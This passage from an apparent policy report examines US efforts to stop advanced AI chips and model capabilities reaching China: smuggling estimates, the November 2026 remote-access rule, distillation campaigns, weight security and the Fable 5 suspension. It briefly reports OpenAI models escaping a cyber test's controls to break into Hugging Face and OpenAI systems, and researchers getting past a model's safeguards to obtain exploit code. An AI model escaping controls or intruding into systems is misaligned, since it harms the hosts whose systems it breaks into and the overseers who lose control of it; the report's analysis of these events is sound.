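The 25 percent figure comes partly from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators detect roughly a quarter to a third of cases. Epoch argues that these crimes are a better comparison than drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments too. That seems reasonable, but nobody has measured the rate for chips. It may be higher for large schemes, which leave more records and involve more people who might talk. If the biggest schemes have already come to light, Epoch's total is too high.

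The known cases are also very uneven. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost nine-tenths of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents, while the 1,776 chips that Epoch counts for Hao Global, based on the plea deal, are less than 1 percent. Sun's guilty plea, which came after Epoch published its estimate, strengthens the Supermicro part of it. The Megaspeed case has produced no charges, and if the company is innocent, the total should be considerably lower.

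#### Other estimates

CNAS had estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Its researchers modelled two routes: shell companies that buy small batches from resellers, and real cloud companies that order in bulk and send some of the chips on. An analyst at ChinaTalk, a publication about Chinese technology and policy, later used the CNAS figure to project smuggling in 2025. Epoch compares both estimates with its own, giving 90 percent intervals in brackets:

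| Year and unit | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, chips | CNAS: 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| 2024, H100-equivalents | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025, chips | ChinaTalk: 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| 2025, H100-equivalents | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) |

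Epoch's estimates are higher mainly because it assumes smugglers carried newer chips. It thinks about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s or B300s, which are each more powerful than an H100. The three estimates are not independent, since ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed much of its resale method from CNAS. An error in the estimate of how many chips a typical Chinese dealer sells would affect all three.

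In one comparison of chip-related trade, China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Smuggling could explain part of the gap if exporters gave a false destination. But two countries' trade records often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. Customs categories are also too broad to show how many of the goods were restricted AI chips.

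### Memory attached to a weak processor

A buyer can also exploit the wording of the rules. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and since December 2024 the United States has restricted its sale to China as a separate part. Industry analysts have reported that a company outside China can get round this by packaging the memory with a processor too weak to need a licence and exporting the two as a single product. Someone in China then removes the memory and uses it with a more powerful chip.

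If the reports are right, nobody has to lie about the buyer or the destination, so the usual checks would not catch this trade. To detect it, an official would have to ask why such a weak processor needs so much expensive memory. Estimates like Epoch's would also miss it, because they count finished AI chips and servers.

### Inspections and the people to carry them out

Dummy servers can fool an inspector who only counts machines and reads serial numbers, but they are much less likely to fool one who switches the servers on and runs a program on the chips. Advance notice also makes deception easier. The conspirators in the Supermicro case knew an inspection was coming and had time to prepare the warehouse.

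BIS has had little money for this work. CNAS put the bureau's whole budget at $191 million in 2025, less than a tenth of what Supermicro's Southeast Asian customer spent on servers. BIS spent about $55 million on enforcing export controls, while CNAS estimates that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported deals. Gerut reports that Congress has since added $44 million, and that the Trump administration has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions for fiscal 2027, which would double the workforce. BIS can also now hire export control officers in Taiwan and Finland.

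The government says it has charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. BIS also announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026, but most of that money came from two cases that did not involve smuggled AI chips. Applied Materials paid $252 million over chipmaking equipment, and Cadence agreed to pay $95 million over chip-design technology.

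More staff would help, but a lawyer whom Gerut interviewed said that most investigations take years, so charges often come long after the buyer has started using the chips. A company's own employees may know about the smuggling much sooner. The Senate has passed a bill that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. The bill then went to the House of Representatives.

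### Location verification

CNAS proposes that chip designers add software that lets an owner prove a chip is not in China. In one method, a trusted computer sends the chip a random number and measures how long the chip takes to return it, signed with a secret key stored inside the chip. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a round trip between them over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply to the Singapore computer in 5 milliseconds would show that the chip is within 500 kilometres of it.

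Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but its owner cannot make it seem closer, because they cannot make the signal travel faster. The weak point is the secret key. A dummy server without the key would fail immediately, but if smugglers could extract it, they could leave a small device in Malaysia to respond in place of a chip in China.

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would make verifying a chip's location a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. As drafted, the bill would let companies do this through inspections, their own written assurances or signals from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The choice of method matters because the conspirators in the Supermicro case were good at faking inspections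 and written assurances.

Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal training, makes a similar point in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, based on the text of the committee's bill. The bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require surprise ones, so a company could move or replace chips before the auditors arrive. The Commerce Department would also have up to a year to impose the requirement.

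The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Nvidia did not respond to MIT Technology Review's request for confirmation, but its later actions support Foster's account. In early December 2026 it announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for American government audits.

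Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that by then congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The act was not yet law, although Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

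Tracking would do little about the hundreds of thousands of chips that smugglers have probably already taken into China, since their owners have no reason to install the software. If a new chip failed a location check, investigators would know which sale to look into, perhaps within days. The chip would still be gone, although Nvidia could refuse to service it. A chip that never leaves Malaysia would pass every location check, even if a company in China were using it over the internet.

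## How can a barred company use chips it never imports?

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia's newest chips without importing them by renting them in a data centre in Malaysia. Its engineers log in over the internet, upload their code and training data, run the job for weeks or months and download the finished weights. The data centre's operator still owns the chips. This is called remote access, and American export controls generally allowed it until November 2026.

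Renting chips is easier to control than smuggling them, because an operator can cut off a customer but nobody can recall a server that has been smuggled into China. However, a customer that is cut off keeps any models it has already trained and downloaded.

### Why renting was lawful

In January 2009, long before it restricted AI chips, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's reasoning that the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

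In October 2023 BIS began requiring a licence to send advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the rule did not expressly state whether it covered renting out the chips' computing power. The Biden administration's Diffusion Framework would have restricted some rentals, but the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025. Tom's Hardware reported that Chinese companies could then use restricted Nvidia chips abroad as long as a compliant third party owned and managed them.

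The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that BIS could have acted sooner by attaching conditions to its chip export licences. Carnegie thinks the government held back because it did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

### How much do Chinese companies rent?

Most of the known renting is in Southeast Asia. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips there. Chinese companies probably rent chips in the United States too, but much less is known about that. Carnegie suggests they prefer other countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

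The research firm SemiAnalysis has reported that ByteDance is the largest customer of Oracle, the American cloud company, and that their biggest joint site, in Southeast Asia, might reach the equivalent of 250,000 B300 chips in the summer of 2026. A B300 is worth roughly 2 to 3.5 H100s, depending on the kind of arithmetic, so this site alone could hold the equivalent of 500,000 H100s or more. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 was in the same range.

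The national totals are much rougher. One analyst at ChinaTalk added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and estimated Western cloud access, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents for all of China. In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a colleague estimated demand instead and got 2.8 million. He admits to a good deal of guessing and had already seen the first figure, so the match is weak confirmation. Neither total measures renting alone.

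*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* offers a very loose upper bound on how much China rents. About 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, but that figure covers every customer in the world and is more than three times ChinaTalk's total for all Chinese computing power, rented or owned.

### The rule of November 2026

A new BIS rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an interim final rule, so it applies while the public can still comment, until 19 January 2027. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes that unusual phrase as a sign that the administration was divided over whether to issue the rule.

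The main provision requires a licence for chips going to certain data centres outside the United States. A seller needs one if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, more than 12 million units of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or any of 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. A foreign subsidiary counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places. BIS reviews applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the trade outright.

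A data centre cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a customer's work between buildings, because the limit applies across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads over a network as if they were one. An operator that imports chips for local customers and rents them to a Chinese company a year later needs a licence of its own at that point. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule also covers a data centre whose customer is not Chinese but trains or supplies models for a Chinese company.

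To enforce these rules, BIS relies on sellers to investigate their customers' customers. A chip seller must obtain the data centre's screening records, including records of whether anyone in a listed country directly or indirectly owns or controls the data centre's customers. If the data centre can't or won't supply them, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Under the older system, a seller could learn little about a buyer and ship anyway. The new system still depends on records, and the Supermicro defendants allegedly produced false ones for years.

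Data centres that were already providing this much computing power to listed companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the rule's effective date, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the text of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks the next video on a social media app or suggests products in an online shop. The system must do nothing else, and the exporter must report the arrangement to BIS. Software that generates new content does not qualify. The same chips can run a recommender and, later that day, train a language model, so these limits can be enforced only as far as someone can check what the customer is running.

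The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, because a chip installed there has never been exported.

### What 12 million units amounts to

The unit is total processing performance, or TPP. To calculate it for a chip, BIS takes the most operations the chip can do per second, in trillions, and multiplies by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The second step stops a chip from scoring higher just because it uses shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

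989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

Newer chips reach the limit sooner. National Law Review calculates that 223 B300s are enough, or four of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks.

This limit is tiny by the standards of frontier training. With 757 H100s, just under the limit, the GPT-4 training run described earlier would take nearly three years instead of 78 days. At its planned size, the ByteDance site in Southeast Asia would be about 1,100 times the limit. The campus Oracle is building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, with over 300,000 B300-equivalents, would be at least 1,350 times the limit. So the rule should catch any serious attempt to train a frontier model at a single foreign site, provided sellers and operators tell the truth.

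It is easier to stay under the limit when running a finished model than when training one. The Chinese military laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s could rent that many and stay far below the limit. A larger user could apparently rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and stay below it at every one. Training one large model this way would be awkward, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites would make them "linked". But separate copies of a finished model can run in separate places.

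### Licences for whole countries

The remote access control depends on who uses the chips. A second provision now requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The Megaspeed case had raised suspicions about Southeast Asia shortly before.

Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this second requirement if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), these reports include the product, the quantity, the parties and their ultimate parents. An American cloud company can therefore fill a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. But the exemption does not cover remote access, so renting more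 than 12 million TPP of that capacity to ByteDance would still require a licence.

The United Arab Emirates has separate terms. Chips going there also need a licence, according to Holland & Knight, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own AI chip and have a foreign foundry make it. Foundries already had to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they could show otherwise, and they now have fewer ways to do so. The rule affects some friendly countries too, and Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that BIS has not already approved. It also formally removes the Diffusion Framework, including its control on model weights.

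### Does BIS have the authority?

BIS had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export, so it regulates rentals through its rules on hardware. When a data centre begins serving Chinese customers above the limit, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer of the chips, which can require a licence even if the chips stay in the same rack.

The theory is most convincing for chips that haven't shipped yet, since exporters have long had to consider what a buyer will do with their goods. It is harder to defend for chips that a Malaysian company bought lawfully two years ago. WilmerHale points out that the rule requires such operators to get a licence within 90 days but doesn't identify which existing prohibition the licence would lift.

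BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export control law to the use of chips through cloud services. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed the new law. A company challenging the rule in court could ask why BIS wanted a power it now claims it already had. The bill has some support from both parties but had not passed when BIS issued the rule, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

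BIS also says that some of the renting was illegal all along. It now reads the 2023 phrase "for an entity" as covering any export where a Chinese company was the main remote user, with more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable", though the advice of 2009 and 2014 seems to justify stronger criticism.

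Nvidia had set a similar condition earlier in November, telling data centre operators that 51 percent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. Meeting that condition would no longer be enough, because an operator with 10,000 H100s could do so and still rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies, more than six times the new limit.

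The June order against foreigners' use of two Anthropic models had already strained the same doctrine. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that legal commentators saw the order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to a running AI model.

### Southeast Asia's response

Neither Singapore nor Malaysia is fighting the rule. Singapore said on 17 November that it had begun talks with the United States about trusted access for companies in Singapore, according to CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said "We will comply" and that he expected the two governments to find common ground. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that Malaysia had pledged to tell data centre operators not to serve companies on an American blacklist. Malaysia also plans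 to require data centres to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

They have reason to be careful. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or tighter licensing. Malaysia also has the most to lose in the region. The bank CIMB estimates that, in the worst case, the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off Malaysia's growth in 2027. That case assumes that data centres suffer six months of disruption and developers postpone a quarter of the capacity under construction.

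Local operators with Chinese customers face the greatest difficulty. Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies, told CNA he expects new projects to be delayed by months, because lenders won't finance a building without knowing when the chips will arrive. Businesses in the region can still rent from American cloud companies, but he says the rule hurts "the ambition to be the place where the computing sits". The rule may therefore move business from Southeast Asian companies to American ones even when no Chinese customer is involved.

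### Beijing and the Shenzhen meeting

China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle the matter. An obvious one is to resume its ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States. According to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, China had suspended the ban, and the suspension was due to expire later in November.

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. According to the Chinese account, they promised more cooperation on AI, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reports that neither that account nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned AI chips. The leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

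*Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney, 2026), a legal commentary dated 3 December, still describes the rule as BIS first issued it. The rule is too new for any evidence of its effect, which will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants. Existing services can continue until February while their operators apply. If BIS approves most applications, Chinese companies will keep their rented chips and Washington will mainly gain a better record of who is using them.

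## How are a closed model's abilities copied or stolen?

A Chinese company that loses access to rented chips can still get answers from an American model, often by paying a reseller. With enough answers, it can train its own model to do part of what the American one does, a method called distillation. Stealing the weights would give it the whole model, but it would have to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider.

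### Training one model on another's answers

Engineers call the model they copy from the teacher and the model they are training the student. A simple project has four steps:

1. The developer chooses a skill, such as repairing software, and collects thousands of tasks that need it. The teacher can write many of the tasks too.
2. The developer sends the tasks to the teacher and saves the answers, with the step-by-step reasoning if the teacher shows it.
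3. It removes duplicates and wrong answers.
4. It trains the student on the rest, adjusting the student's weights until its answers come out similar.

Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI offers customers tools for it. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, shows how little data it can require. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate several AI agents.

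CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that the teacher can also grade the student's attempts at hard problems, and training then rewards the student for what worked. A weak model can check a sum, but only a very capable one can judge whether a large program still works after a rewrite in another programming language.

Alibaba compared the two approaches on its own Qwen3 models in 2025. A student model that copied finished answers scored 55.0 percent on a mathematics competition, while one that made its own attempts and learned from the teacher's corrections scored 74.4 percent. The second method used about a tenth of the computing power of ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error without a teacher. Alibaba owned both models, so it could see the teacher's internal probabilities, whereas someone copying a rival's closed model usually sees only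 text. Microsoft researchers later made a version of the method work with text alone.

Distillation works best on narrow skills. It cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, according to Reuters, and the copying model still needs a solid base of general knowledge, which takes a lot of computing power to build. The Shanghai researchers warned that developers who rely too heavily on distillation will depend on other companies' breakthroughs. Safeguards transfer badly because people copying a model collect its useful answers and have little reason to collect its refusals. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that the weaker safeguards make the copies more dangerous than the originals, especially if their developers then publish the weights.

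### The accusations of 2026

In that February announcement, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |
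| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic says it identified the companies from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers. It also says it detected MiniMax's activity while it was still under way, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. The announcement gives Anthropic's conclusions but not the underlying records, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the matter.

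Other American developers reported similar activity. In a 12 February memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* reports that OpenAI told the committee DeepSeek employees had written code to automatically collect answers from OpenAI's models and had used third parties to get around OpenAI's restrictions. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts but did not say who was behind it.

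The list of accused companies grew over the year. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) recounts that Anthropic said Alibaba had run the "largest known distillation attack" against it between 22 April and 5 June. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cyber defence agency CISA named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, according to *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Defense One, 2026).

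Moonshot has denied that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design, according to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. This denial doesn't address the separate charge that Moonshot used false accounts. The Chinese embassy called the White House's version of the accusations "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but promised nothing specific.

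Some critics in the United States had little sympathy either. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that Anthropic had recently paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had downloaded pirated copies of their books for training. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

Distillation is also not clearly theft under the law. Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competitors, but breaking those terms is a breach of contract, not necessarily a crime. Using false credentials may be fraud under American law, according to CNAS. Just Security considers it an open question whether a model's answers can be trade secrets at all.

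### How much of China's progress does it explain?

A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. But two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

To measure the effect of the distilled data directly, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, once with the data and once without. CNAS says that outside researchers have neither the base model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They therefore have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the amount of text involved. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes.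 By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples to fine-tune R1, the reasoning model that made it famous in January 2025.

CNAS says that even a third of the extracted text would exceed R1's examples "by orders of magnitude". An equal third would in fact be about 8 to 21 times as much. The shares were also far from equal. If all exchanges were about the same length, DeepSeek's part was:

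150,000 ÷ 16,000,000 × 150 to 400 billion ≈ 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens

That is less than R1's fine-tuning data. Anthropic's figures are good evidence that MiniMax copied on a huge scale, but much weaker evidence about DeepSeek. However, they cover only the activity Anthropic detected on Claude, and OpenAI's complaint was mainly about DeepSeek.

The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that a team led by academics at the Chinese Academy of Sciences used unusual prompts to get past the identities that models had been trained to give. Alibaba's Qwen-Max then identified itself as Claude, and DeepSeek-V3 replied that OpenAI had created it. These replies are another possible sign of distillation, but the internet is full of text written by American chatbots, so a model could pick up such a reply without anyone deliberately distilling another model.

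Test scores don't settle how much distillation has contributed to Chinese companies' progress. Chinese models come closer to American ones in science and programming than on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. This could be because programming skill is easier to distil, but CNAS concedes that the scores would look the same if Chinese companies had concentrated on skills that customers pay for. CNAS also argues that companies in such a competitive market would not put this much effort into distillation if it didn't help. That is a good reason to think distillation helps them, but not to think it is the main cause of their progress.

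Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that distillation mostly helps with post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model's skills. He said pre-training, which builds the model's basic abilities, needs large amounts of computing power. On this view, stopping distillation would slow the updates between major releases, while losing access to chips would slow the major releases. His account fits the public evidence better than the US official's claim.

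### Why developers can't simply block it

In Anthropic's example of the requests it saw, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. Any consultant might send such a request, and it becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts working together. Individual accounts are also hard to identify by their volume of use. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a programmer who uses Claude every day could easily reach.

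Resellers make distillation harder to detect because the distillers' requests are mixed with those of many ordinary Chinese customers who want a product they can't buy directly. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

A distiller can spread its requests across several developers and the cloud companies that also sell access to their models, so no single company sees them all. Amazon's cloud business promises customers that it will not share their requests or the answers with the model's developer. This protects honest customers' secrets, but it also hides distillation from the developer, which is best placed to recognise it. Developers could share what they find with each other, but they are unsure how much American competition and privacy law allows. CNAS wants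 the government to clarify that they may share signs of a distillation campaign without sharing what customers wrote.

The available defences against distillation also make the product worse for legitimate users. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Google stopped showing users the full reasoning of its Gemini models, probably for fear of distillation, even though prominent early research on reasoning had built on it. Anthropic has tightened identity checks on students, security researchers and start-ups. In October it also stopped users from editing conversation history in ways that could expose Claude's reasoning, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). These measures make distillation slower and more expensive, but developers can't stop customers from keeping the answers they buy.

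### Stealing the weights

Distillation gets round the security that protects a model's weights, since the distiller never needs the file. The usual yardstick for that security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. It defines five levels by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who try many targets and take what is easy
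3. criminal syndicates and disloyal employees
4. routine operations by the most capable state agencies
5. the same agencies' highest-priority operations

RAND considered level 5 out of reach at the time and thought developers would probably need government help to get there.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it gave one of the more specific public accounts of a developer's security. It said its protections should stop most criminal groups and other non-state attackers, but it excluded sophisticated insiders and attackers with the resources of a state from that claim. By the company's own account, then, its security was about level 3 at best. It may have improved since, but a developer at level 3 would not expect to keep out a determined Chinese intelligence agency, the thief American officials worry about most.

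Model weights can leak without a spy agency's involvement. In the best-known case, Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the file online. Insiders also put other secrets at risk. In 2024 the Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

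A more recent intrusion came from a developer's own models. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on a cyber test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research systems, according to an OpenAI statement linked in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026). The incident showed that a frontier model could get into a leading laboratory's internal systems, although it was not a theft of weights by a rival. RAND's levels are based on the assumption that skilled attackers are scarce and expensive. That may change if a model can take over AISI's hardened test network for $168, so a developer that does not improve its security could become more vulnerable.

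### Washington's response to copying

The White House set out its policy in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of industrial-scale distillation, according to WYSU (2026). The government promised to share information with American developers, help them coordinate and look for ways to hold the foreign companies accountable, but the memorandum itself imposed no penalties.

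A day earlier, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. It would direct the government to identify, punish and deter what the bill calls model extraction attacks. In mid-November, Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it.

The main threat has been to add developers to the Entity List, a US government list of foreign organisations that cannot buy controlled American goods without a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that listings and sanctions would be "on the table" for covert distillation that amounted to theft. By mid-October the government had listed no Chinese developer for distillation, according to Zhou.

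A listing might not achieve much anyway. CNAS points out that American companies could still lawfully serve a listed customer, because BIS does not treat answering questions over the internet as exporting a controlled item. The listing would mainly restrict the customer's chip purchases, so it would do little to deter a company that has already lost lawful access to American chips. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, yet Anthropic says it caught Zhipu distilling Claude in 2026.

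CNAS and Just Security therefore favour using the president's emergency economic powers, which could forbid American companies to provide AI services to named developers and eventually freeze those developers' assets. That would hurt companies that want foreign customers and investors. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting critical minerals. The order would also depend on American companies recognising banned customers, which false accounts prevent.

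The US government has also tried to control the weights directly. The Diffusion Framework of January 2025 required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models abroad. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimate for GPT-4. The Trump administration said it would not enforce the Framework, and the BIS rule of November 2026 removed the control on weights, as Holland & Knight explains. The control would have given officials a say in which foreign data centres could hold an American developer's weights. But it would have done little against theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement, or against distillation, because the weights never leave the developer.

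### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for public use, while only selected partners could use Mythos 5, for defensive security work. The government then learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards, and on 12 June it issued an order against foreigners' use of both models. The order was not meant to stop distillation.

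The Commerce Department's letter covered even foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to RUSI, the letter cited "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it gave no details of the concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

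The two sides disagreed about how serious the flaw was. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the Amazon researchers got the model to find several software weaknesses and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot, found the same weaknesses. If that is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could already get from a Chinese company. But this is Anthropic's account of its own product, and the government had reason to worry about what else a new way round the safeguards might allow.

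On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, about 100 according to reports cited in Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 was available again the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations.

The suspension ended because Anthropic changed its safeguards and promised closer cooperation. It trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless programming requests than the old one did. Anthropic also offered the government early access to future models and dedicated staff and computing power for joint testing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic "agreed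 to proactively detect and address security risks", according to a Financial Times report cited by Engadget.

The episode set no general rule for when the government may suspend a model. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners. OpenAI said such a process should not become "the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Foreign governments had even less say than the companies, and the suspension made some allies more eager to have their own AI models.

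## What changes once a model's weights are public?

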